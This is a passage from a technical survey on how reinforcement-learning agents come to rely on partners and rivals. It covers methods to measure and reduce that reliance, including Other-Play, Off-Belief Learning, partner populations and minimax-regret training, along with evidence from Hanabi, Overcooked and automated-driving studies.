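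A tester can separate sound inference from blind following by measuring influence again after the partner has made mistakes. In the two-round version of the left-or-right task, with anti-experts in one sixth of episodes, the best policy copies the partner in the second round only if the partner was right in the first. For an agent with this policy, changing the partner's second choice should change the agent's action only if the partner's first choice was right. An agent that always copies would change its action in both cases.

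### Signals that nobody uses

Research on communication between agents shows that correlation without intervention can be misleading. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

In one experiment, pairs of agents learned to play games in which both choose an action at the same time and each receives a reward that depends on the two choices. The rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents exchanged messages, which carried no reward or penalty. Each agent's messages carried information about its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans.

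But the messages had almost no effect on the other agent. When Lowe and colleagues changed a message and recalculated the receiver's action probabilities, the effect was within 2% of the lowest possible score in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. When they trained new agents and replaced the messages with random ones before they reached the receiver, the link between an agent's messages and its own actions was just as strong.

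| Mutual information between an agent's message and its own action | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets random messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The link between an agent's messages and its actions came from the design of the network, which produced both from the same internal features. Those features already separated situations by the action they called for, so the messages differed between those situations too. The link largely disappeared when each agent had separate networks for messages and actions.

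A test can also miss reliance that exists. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best response. If the rewards change at random, the best response to "I will choose 1" is action 1 in half the rounds and action 2 in the other half. Averaged over many rounds, the message and the response share no information, although the receiver uses the message every time. The dependence appears only when the calculation accounts for the current rewards.

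The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. This needs some qualification, because the version that Lowe and colleagues tested covers only the receiver's next action, so a message that the receiver remembers and acts on later could score zero. They suggest sampling messages and following behaviour for several steps, which requires more computation. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter version that accounts for how sensitive the receiver is to different messages.

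Lowe and colleagues warn against testing for communication by removing the messages after training. A neural network may fail when part of its input is set to zero, even if that part never contained anything useful. They recommend training one set of agents with the message channel and another without it. Hiding a rival from a trained agent carries the same risk as removing the messages.

An intervention can also have this problem if it shows the learner something it has never seen. The safest changes replace one familiar action with another, as in the left-or-right task. Moving a Pong paddle far from the ball creates an unfamiliar image, so a poor response could mean that the agent was following the paddle or that it couldn't handle the unfamiliar image. The second explanation is less likely if the agent consistently moves towards the paddle's new height.

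Testers do not always have access to the policy they want to examine. In one experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a second network that learned to predict the other agents' actions, and calculated influence from those predictions. Prediction errors make the estimate noisy, so the researchers counted influence only when the other agent was in view, because the predictions were more accurate then.

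### Inside the network

Researchers can also test whether an agent's memory contains information about its partner. They often use a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact from the activity of a network's units. If the probe predicts accurately on new data, the activity contains information about that fact in a form that is easy to extract.

DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* probed the 512-unit memory of agents trained in GoalCycle3D for signs of whether the expert was present. It found individual "social neurons" whose activity had opposite signs when the expert was present and absent. Ten repetitions of the analysis identified largely the same units.

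The results differed starkly between agents, which the team attributes at least partly to the attention loss, an extra task of predicting where the expert is. This task directly trains an agent to represent the expert, so social neurons in an agent trained on it are not evidence that reward alone produced them. The team also altered the units' activity and measured the effect on the probe. This test identifies the units the probe depends on, but the agent may use different ones to decide where to go.

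The team also found a "goal neuron" by looking for units whose activity varied distinctively during an episode. It became active when the agent entered a sphere and stayed active while the agent was inside, whether the sphere gave a reward or a penalty. This does not by itself explain why the agent kept following a partner that led it to the wrong spheres, because the agent also received its last reward as an input, and other units could have kept track of it. A more relevant probe would test whether the agent's memory records that its partner has been wrong.

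*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* looked for a more detailed record of the partner. Its Overcooked experiments used partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. The learner had an extra action that told its partner which of the two jobs to do, so it could earn more reward by finding out what the partner was good at. The learner had no extra prediction task.

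The researchers trained probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the learner's memory, using episodes with 46 different partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random data, but their accuracy improved as the learner spent time with its partner. Accuracy was highest for learners that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much lower for learners that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign the jobs.

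Probes also became more accurate during the episode for learners that had trained with only one partner, and were more accurate for these learners than for those that could not assign jobs. Learners trained with one partner had no opportunity to learn how to respond to a faster or slower one, but their memory probably contained traces of the partner's speed because they had observed it moving. A successful probe therefore shows that information about a partner is present, but not that the agent uses it.

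A further experiment gives better evidence of use. Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The learner had met such changes in training. Its memory moved from the pattern typical of the first kind of partner to that of the second. It also began to assign its partner mostly to serving, and the rate of soup production recovered.

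The memory and the behaviour changed together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. The researchers proposed transplanting the memory from the end of one episode into an agent starting another, to test whether a stored record of a partner helps when an agent meets that partner again. If an agent with a transplanted memory treated a slow server as a fast one, its behaviour would clearly depend on that record.

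*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested whether an agent trained in Overcooked can predict its partner's moves. The agent predicted the next state of the kitchen after its own chosen action, and the researchers inferred the predicted move by comparing the partner's predicted position with its current one. Positions alone cannot distinguish a partner that puts an onion in a pot from one that stands still, although the full prediction also includes the contents of the pot. Accurate predictions show that the agent has learned something about its partner's habits. Testing whether the agent's actions depend on those predictions would still require changing the predictions and checking whether it acts differently.

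## Training methods that weaken the dependence

Training can weaken an agent's dependence on others by limiting what it sees of them, for example by hiding an expert for part of each episode, adding solo episodes or concealing a rival's price. Researchers can also change how an agent interprets its partners' actions, which partners it trains with, or which tasks they do together. With most of these methods, the agent earns less reward with the partners it would otherwise have relied on.

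### Other-Play

Conventions often form where the rules treat several options alike. Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play so that agents gain nothing from an arbitrary choice between such options. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the average return when the two agents play together. Other-Play looks for

π* = argmax_π E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, a way of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after that relabelling, and E_φ is the average over all symmetries. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode.

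Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and one has a reward of 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull the same one of the nine and get 1. But the rules don't distinguish those nine levers, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11.

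Other-Play shuffles the nine equal levers during training. If an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p, its average return with a relabelled copy of itself is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The first term covers the cases where both agents pull the 0.9 lever. The second covers the cases where both pull one of the other nine levers, and they choose the same one one time in nine. The total is highest when p is 1, and the trained agents did settle on the 0.9 lever, both with their own partners and with agents from other runs.

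This choice earns 0.1 less than an established pair could earn, and the gap can be much larger. By the same formula, an Other-Play agent should choose the odd lever even if its reward is only 0.12, because choosing among the other nine earns strangers 0.11 on average. That is sensible for a single meeting, but two agents who will meet many times would do better to settle on a lever worth 1. If all ten levers give the same reward, none stands out, and Other-Play earns 0.1 like any other method.

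Other-Play applies the same idea to simple codes. In the card game where "red" can come to mean "play the newest card", it swaps the colours between the two agents in half the episodes. Such a code then succeeds half the time, no more often than guessing, so the agents have no incentive to develop one.

In Hanabi, Other-Play greatly raised the average cross-play score. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but agents with more complex networks learned different strategies. In the test with 20 people, two people played each deck, one with the Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent. The Other-Play team scored higher on 15 decks and lower on three. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents together and training agents to reason a fixed number of steps about one another. Neither gave high cross-play scores in Hanabi, and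 they point out that both would also fail in the lever game.

Designers have to supply the symmetries for Other-Play, and the method gives no way to choose between conventions that relabelling leaves unchanged. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, in which the players lose a point whenever they choose differently. After matching in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Swapping the levers' names changes neither rule, so both are optimal under Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches.

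*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to transformations that roughly preserve a policy's expected score without being simple relabellings. The paper reports 11 such transformations learned for Hanabi. Policies trained with them averaged 23.59 points when paired with transformed versions of themselves. Those partners came from the same transformations used in training, so the score does not measure how well the policies would play with unfamiliar agents.

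Other-Play reduces agents' reliance on conventions but does little to stop them from following an informed partner. In the left-or-right task, swapping the names of the two sides leaves the expert just as accurate, so copying the expert is still the best policy.

### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, change how an agent interprets its partner. The agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed baseline policy, π₀, and that all future actions will come from π₁, the policy it is learning. If h is what the agent has observed and z is a full account of the game so far, including the parts hidden from it, the value of action a is

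Q(h, a) = Σ_z P₀(z | h) · [R(z, a) + V₁(z, a)]

P₀(z | h) is the probability of z if everyone had followed the baseline. R(z, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁(z, a) is the expected later reward if everyone follows π₁ from then on. The new policy gives more probability to actions with higher values:

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a)/T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(h, a′)/T)

The smaller the positive number T, the more strongly the policy favours the best action.

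If the baseline acts at random, P₀ excludes anything the partner might have meant, because random actions are not evidence about the hidden state. In Hanabi, the agent keeps only the literal content of a hint. The speaker gains nothing from a private code, because its estimate of V₁ accounts for the listener treating every message as random.

The agent can still learn to give useful literal information, because it expects its partner to use that information well. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, end the game for a fixed reward of 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Bob can guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or take 0.5 points instead.

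If Bob treats the light as random, a guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning removed the barrier and earned 5 with every partner trained in the same way. Self-play agents agreed on a code for the light and earned 10 with their own partners, but with other partners they earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 the rest. If Alice expected Bob's future actions to be random too, she would end the game for 1, because she could not trust him to use what he saw.

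For a given baseline and value of T, the method has exactly one solution, so separately trained agents should learn the same policy. This holds only when players take turns. If they act at the same time, as in the lever game, there are no past actions to reinterpret and the method is the same as self-play. Designers can avoid this by putting the moves in a fixed order and hiding each one until all players have acted, though the order may affect the result.

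Calculating P₀ exactly is impractical in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues first train a second network to predict a player's hidden cards from games played by the baseline. At each turn, the learner draws a plausible hand from this network, simulates its own action and its partner's reply, and updates its estimate from the simulated result. An ordinary self-play agent given the same beliefs as an extra input could still develop a code and ignore what the beliefs mean.

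With a random baseline, the agent also loses inferences that would hold for almost any sensible partner. Hu and colleagues restore some of them by repeating the training with the finished policy as the new baseline. A level 2 agent then interprets its partner as a level 1 player, who gives useful facts and avoids bad moves on purpose.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot trained to imitate people |
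|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Taking hints literally lowers self-play scores by about three points, and level 4 agents recover almost all of that loss. The SAD agents used different networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Level 1 agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the number of another 28%, and the cards in this group that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour.

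More inference does not help with every partner. With an agent that mainly used hints about numbers, the average score rose from 10.83 at level 1 to 15.99 at level 2 but fell to 14.46 at level 4. With an agent that mainly used hints about colours, the score rose at every level, from 13.21 to 21.78. Each level adds assumptions about how a partner plays, and these assumptions fit some partners better than others.

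Off-Belief Learning can also stop an agent from following an informed partner, but it reduces performance more. In the left-or-right task, a level 1 agent would treat the expert's choice as random and use its own cue. An anti-expert could not mislead it, but it would lose the 15 percentage points that copying an expert gains. A level 2 agent would assume that its partner had acted sensibly on good information, so it would copy the partner and be misled by an anti-expert.

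### Partner populations

An agent can also learn to cope with many conventions instead of avoiding them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called Fictitious Co-Play. Researchers train 32 agents separately through self-play and keep three versions of each: one untrained, one that has reached half its final reward and one fully trained. The separate runs supply different conventions, and the earlier versions supply different levels of skill. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions. Because these no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

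The earlier versions made the largest difference in Overcooked.

| Test partner | Deliveries after training with all versions | Deliveries after training with only the finished versions |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Fully trained self-play agents are all competent, though their conventions may differ. An agent trained only with them never had to compensate for a partner that did little, and it delivered almost nothing when paired with untrained partners. Varying the partners' network designs helped somewhat when the training pool lacked earlier versions of the partners, but didn't help when the pool included them.

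Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries on average, and people preferred it to every alternative. It used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents used one much more than the other. It also outscored an agent that had trained with a model of human players, but that model was built from half of a set of only five recorded games per kitchen, so more human data might have narrowed the gap.

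Training with a population of partners works only if the population resembles the partners the agent will meet. In Hanabi, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored well below the Off-Belief Learning agent with human-like partners, perhaps because practice with many private conventions does not teach an agent the one that people use. In Overcooked, a pool of partners trained for reward makes only onion soup, so it includes no partner like the person in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* who wants to cook with tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games may need impractically large populations.

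Later methods deliberately create varied training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to score well with itself but badly with earlier ones. A partner could do this by recognising unfamiliar partners and sabotaging the game, so CoMeDi adds a training term to discourage sabotage. In a test with 25 people, only the CoMeDi agent averaged more than the 3.25 that participants scored with an expert human partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method that instead uses a population of simulated agents to train a model that generates partners. The model can be adjusted with a small amount of human data.

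More variety on average does not guarantee better cooperation. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in several populations disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Average disagreement was highest in CoMeDi's population (0.429) and lowest in the population used to train their own best agent (0.299). However, the latter population had no near-duplicates, whereas another method designed for diversity produced two almost identical agents in one kitchen. Their best agent also trained in many more kitchens, so its success with people doesn't show which kind of variety matters most.

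Training with a population of partners makes an agent less dependent on one partner's conventions or level of skill. In competitive games, training against a population of rivals can likewise make it less dependent on a single rival. The agent can still use helpful behaviour, because a learner with memory can follow skilled partners and compensate for weak ones. But the pools described here contain no anti-experts, so the agent never practises with a partner that is competent and consistently wrong.

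### Varying the task

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept a single self-play partner and varied the environment instead. They first tested this in a small game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. In a fixed version of the game, self-play agents learned habits such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which failed with partners that had learned the reverse. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play could adjust to either habit but failed when the squares moved.

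When the starting points and green squares changed every training episode, a habit tied to one location no longer worked. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the fixed version, which they had never seen. An agent that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955.

Jha and colleagues then trained agents in randomly generated Overcooked kitchens and tested them with 80 people in two kitchens that were not part of the training. Their agents outscored Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those two kitchens, but scored lower than E3T agents that had also trained there. E3T adds randomness to the partner's behaviour and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. In 100 new kitchens, however, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored nothing with unfamiliar partners.

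People rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that yielding to people may have lowered the score, since these agents also yield when a person plays badly. Further training in one kitchen improved cross-play there but made the agent worse in new kitchens.

Varying the task does not remove every convention. In Zhang and colleagues' game, where both players must reach the same goal, agents trained with many goal positions still did badly with new partners. The results of the two games may differ because a rule such as "go to the nearer goal" often sends players on opposite sides to different squares, as the first game requires, but does not help them agree on one square. Zhang and colleagues also trained several self-play agents across many kitchens. In a ring-shaped kitchen,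 some of these agents preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

To make use of these remaining differences, they trained a new agent with the whole group, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, and its cross-play scores were clearly lower without this task. This agent did best in their study with 73 people, who also found it less frustrating than the alternatives. However, these studies used the original Overcooked, which Gessler and colleagues consider inadequate for comparing methods of coordinating with new partners.

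Training on varied tasks does not stop an agent from following an informed partner if the partner is right in all of them. The GoalCycle3D agent was trained in worlds of many sizes and layouts, but it still followed an anti-expert.

### Adapting to the partner

An agent that has learned to follow many conventions may follow its partner even when the partner is willing to do something better. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) attributes this to training populations in which each partner keeps to one convention. The learner never meets a partner that would change its behaviour, so it has no reason to suggest an alternative.

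ConventionPlay starts with a population of self-play agents and groups them into conventions by how well they score with one another. It then trains a set of partners, each of which learns to cooperate with agents from only some of the groups. Finally, it trains an agent with both the self-play agents and these partners. To earn the most reward, this agent has to find out whether its partner can adopt a better convention and, if not, accept the current one.

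Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, the partner is using a convention that earns 0.4 per round, and a better one would earn 1. Following the partner earns 8 in total. If the agent instead tries the better convention for four rounds and earns nothing in them, it then earns 16 if the partner switches and 6.4 if the agent has to return to the partner's convention. Trying earns more on average if the chance of a switch is more than one in six.

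Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, players chose matching actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they met at one of six landmarks, and in the third they shared the work of making an object. Sriraman and colleagues report that, when conventions differed in value, the method gained 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and lost 0% to 5% with fixed ones. The table gives percentage scores for the versions in which every convention had a different value.

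| Game | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptive partners | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Making an object | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The ranges are approximate. With adaptive partners, ConventionPlay sometimes beat the best alternative in a game by only about three to five points. In a version of the third game where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3. Sriraman and colleagues describe the results as broadly equal when all conventions were equally good, since there was no better option to look for.

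Testing the partner takes extra rounds. In the matching game, ConventionPlay agents took three to six rounds to accept a fixed partner's poor convention, while most other agents took one to three. The experiments involved small numbers of conventions and no human partners. The method addresses excessive deference to a partner's convention, but its agents still learn from what their partners do. Their probing tests whether a partner is flexible, not whether it is right about a hidden fact.

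In other work from 2026, agents also work out during play, without further training, what kind of partner they have. Sriraman and colleagues describe a method by Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues that trains several specialists for different groups of partners and uses a classifier to choose between them during the game. The best agent in Zhang and colleagues' study uses a single network. A simple classifier applied to the network's memory could tell whether a partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate during the episode. With human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. Zhang and colleagues caution that the network captures a partner's broad skill level but not its specific intentions.

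This kind of inference can preserve the benefit of a good partner while limiting the harm from a bad one, as in the two-round version of the left-or-right task. To learn it, an agent needs training partners that differ in the relevant way. An agent trained only with skilled and unskilled partners may learn to estimate skill, and could then mistake a skilful anti-expert for an expert.

### Worst-case training

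Even if misleading partners appear in training, they may be too rare to affect what the agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study the general problem of a proxy goal that matches the intended one in all but a few training situations. Training seldom finds the best policy, so they consider any policy whose average reward is within a small margin ε of the best. They prove that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy can fall within this margin if situations where the two goals differ make up no more than a share ε of training.

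For example, if anti-experts appear in one episode in 200, an agent that always follows its partner loses at most 0.005 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score might never correct this behaviour.

Their alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward in a situation and the best possible reward there. An adversary chooses the mix of situations, Λ, that makes this gap largest, and training looks for the policy that keeps it smallest:

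min_π max_Λ E_θ∼Λ [ max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ) ]

Here θ is a situation and V is the expected reward. If a policy fails whenever the proxy and the intended goal differ, the adversary can choose those situations every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward under any other mix of the same situations. Average-case training does not guarantee this.

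The main proof assumes that the policy can observe which situation it is in. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable. In the left-or-right task, an agent that knew its partner's type could earn 0.95 by copying an expert or doing the opposite of an anti-expert. A memoryless agent that doesn't know the type has a regret of 0.9 with an anti-expert if it always copies, and 0.15 with either partner if it uses its cue. Using the cue minimises its worst-case regret, but with an expert it then earns 15 percentage points less than it would by copying, no matter how rare anti-experts are.

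Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is almost always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "find the cheese". In that maze and one with keys and chests, agents trained for average reward pursued the proxy unless it differed from the goal in about 10% of training mazes. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Agents trained with methods that replayed mazes with high estimated regret generally learned the intended goal from fewer such examples. In the corner maze, all of these methods worked when the proxy and goal differed in 1% of training mazes.

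They also failed in some cases. A method that only replays mazes cannot find a revealing one if none ever appears. Estimating regret is difficult because it requires knowing the best possible score. In the maze with keys and chests, one method estimated this score as the highest seen so far and did worse than ordinary average-case training.

The mouse was always alone, so these experiments did not test misleading partners. The theory could cover such partners if their policies were part of the situation, but the adversary would need to find or create partners that are reliably wrong.

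*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) also uses worst-case training, though with a different aim. It trains an agent against the worst mix of partners from a fixed population, whose members vary in how much they value others' rewards and how strongly they avoid losses. Villin and colleagues report that these agents were more robust than those trained by self-play or with an equal share of each partner, including in a cooking task where players see only part of the kitchen. The method's guarantee covers any mix of the training partners, but not new kinds of partner.

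Training for the worst case can mean maximising a policy's lowest reward across partners or minimising its highest regret, which is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward with the same partner. Maximising the lowest reward suits tasks such as surgery, where a very bad result is unacceptable, but a partner with whom no policy can succeed would then dominate training. Minimising regret avoids this because no policy has much regret with such a partner.

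An adversary that creates new partners can still exploit the definition of regret. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) explain in *ROTATE* that a partner can cooperate perfectly in the situations its ideal teammate would reach and sabotage the game everywhere else. The learner then has high regret but can learn little from that partner. ROTATE therefore also rewards the adversary for creating partners that a suitable teammate could work with in every situation that arises during training. In Overcooked and a food-collecting game, its agents scored substantially higher with unseen teammates than agents trained by earlier methods.

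Wang and colleagues exclude saboteurs because they assume that real teammates act in good faith. But the anti-expert in the left-or-right task could count as competent under their formal definition, since an agent that does the opposite of what the anti-expert does earns 95%. Their method, which they designed to improve teamwork, might therefore produce anti-experts in a similar task.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 Overcooked kitchens and compared two ways of selecting them for training. Agents did better with a human-like partner when kitchens were selected by the agent's return than when they were selected by regret. The comparison used only three random seeds, and it varied the kitchens but not the partners.

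## Evidence from driving systems and teams of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from games and simulated markets. The nearest evidence from systems in use concerns automated cars, which share roads with drivers they never trained with, and language models that read one another's answers. Only some of these systems learned through reinforcement learning. Others learned to copy recorded human actions or to predict where road users will go next. A forecasting model earns no reward for acting, so if it relies on other cars' behaviour, it has a similar weakness, but this doesn't show that reward caused it.

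### Other drivers as sensors

*Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) shows how an automated car can infer the presence of a hidden pedestrian from another driver's behaviour. The other driver's car travels beside the automated one and blocks its view of the pedestrian. The automated car plans with Bayes' rule and a model of human driving, rather than learning a policy by trial and error. The researchers fit the model to human demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates people's goals from their actions.

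If x is the hidden fact and u is the human driver's action, the model of human driving is

P(u | x) ∝ e^(−C(x, u))

C(x, u) is the lowest total cost the driver can expect after action u if x is true. The driver usually, but not always, picks the action with the lower cost.

Suppose that when nobody is crossing, the driver's penalty is 0 for carrying on and 3 for braking. When a pedestrian is crossing, the penalty is 5 for carrying on and 1 for braking. The driver then brakes 98% of the time for a pedestrian and 5% of the time otherwise. If the chance of a pedestrian was 5% beforehand, it rises to 52% when the driver brakes and falls to 0.1% when the driver carries on.

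The second inference is more dangerous. If the driver is distracted half the time, and when distracted drives as though the road were clear, the chance that a pedestrian is there when the driver carries on is 2.6%, or 26 times the car's estimate of 0.1%. Sun and colleagues' planner also ignores any possibility whose probability is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it would leave this pedestrian out of its plan.

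In simulation, Sun and colleagues' planner prepared to stop when the human driver slowed for a pedestrian. A planner that ignored the human driver braked hard once it saw the pedestrian, but too late to give way. When nobody was crossing, the human driver kept going and so did their planner, while a cautious planner slowed unnecessarily. These results show the benefit of using the driver's behaviour as a cue, but they come from one scenario in which the driver always reacted correctly. The simulation did not test what happens when the driver is distracted.

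### Forecasts that depend on irrelevant cars

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested whether forecasting models depend on road users that have no bearing on the outcome. They used recordings from Waymo's automated cars. Five people watched each scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that might have affected how the recording car drove. The researchers then deleted every road user that nobody had marked, leaving 13% of road users on average. This didn't change the recording car's true path, so it shouldn't have changed a good forecast.

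Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. For each scene i, let e_i be the error before the deletion and e′_i the error after it. The average change is

(1/n) · Σ_i |e′_i − e_i|

The absolute change in error matters because 43% of forecasts improved after the deletion, which partly offset those that got worse. For the model MultiPath++, the average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but the average absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across six versions of three models, the average absolute change was between 25% and 38% of the original error. The error changed little in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few, and by up to eight metres in some.

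Some forecasts did not follow the road layout once the other cars were removed, even though every model received a detailed map. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models had used the positions of other cars to infer where a car can drive. This resembles the behaviour of the Pong agents, which relied on the opponent's paddle even when the ball was in view.

The deletions also left scenes much emptier than those in training, which may account for part of the change. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change in error across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres, so the models did distinguish between the two groups. Some of the deleted road users may also have mattered indirectly. For example, the labellers did not have to mark the first car in a queue of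 five, although its braking would eventually affect the car behind the queue.

Removing some road users during training helped, much as hiding the expert did in GoalCycle3D. When the researchers randomly removed stationary road users with a probability of 10%, one model relied on them less, and its average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Its ordinary error also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres.

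### Cars trained by self-play

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because its policies learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with one policy controlling 32 road users at a time. The cars earned reward for reaching points on their route and lost it for collisions and for crossing red lights. The researchers treated stop lines as an instruction to give way and did not penalise cars for crossing them.

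They then set up 63 junctions where a car on the main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines and repeated the test, the outcome changed at only one junction.

The cars must therefore have decided who went first in some other way, probably from each other's position and speed. Without a penalty, a stop line could have influenced them only if they had learned to expect others to stop there, and no such convention formed. In training, every car could see the traffic around it, so the line added no information it needed. On a real road, a wall can hide an approaching car, and the sign may then be the only warning.

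Tests in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own scripted traffic, had similar results. Of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 62% involved no other car that the policy had to deal with. In another 24%, the policy stopped for another car but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy also got stuck when it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, because both cars braked and neither moved to clear the way.

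Sisask and colleagues report that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, among other failures. They had varied how much weight each driver gave to avoiding collisions, so the training traffic included careless drivers, but this did not prevent the problem. Their tests in CARLA do not isolate this problem, because the simulator also has unfamiliar roads and handles steering differently, and some failures had nothing to do with other cars.

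Self-play does not always have this result. An earlier system, Gigaflow, also learned without human driving data and scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. Sisask and colleagues' best-travelled model scored between 17 and 29 on the same routes. Gigaflow used a network about ten times as large and nine separately tuned reward terms.

### Adding a little human driving

A policy can also learn human habits directly. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine reinforcement learning with imitation. They first train a network, τ, to copy human drivers. A second policy, π, then learns through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the first:

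Loss = PPO loss + λ · E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenarios, first among copies of themselves and then among recordings of human traffic. The recorded cars cannot react, so a policy that relies on others to make room will hit them. Recorded cars can also hit the tested car from behind, so the researchers separately counted the collisions that the tested car caused.

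| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded traffic | Collisions it caused among recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
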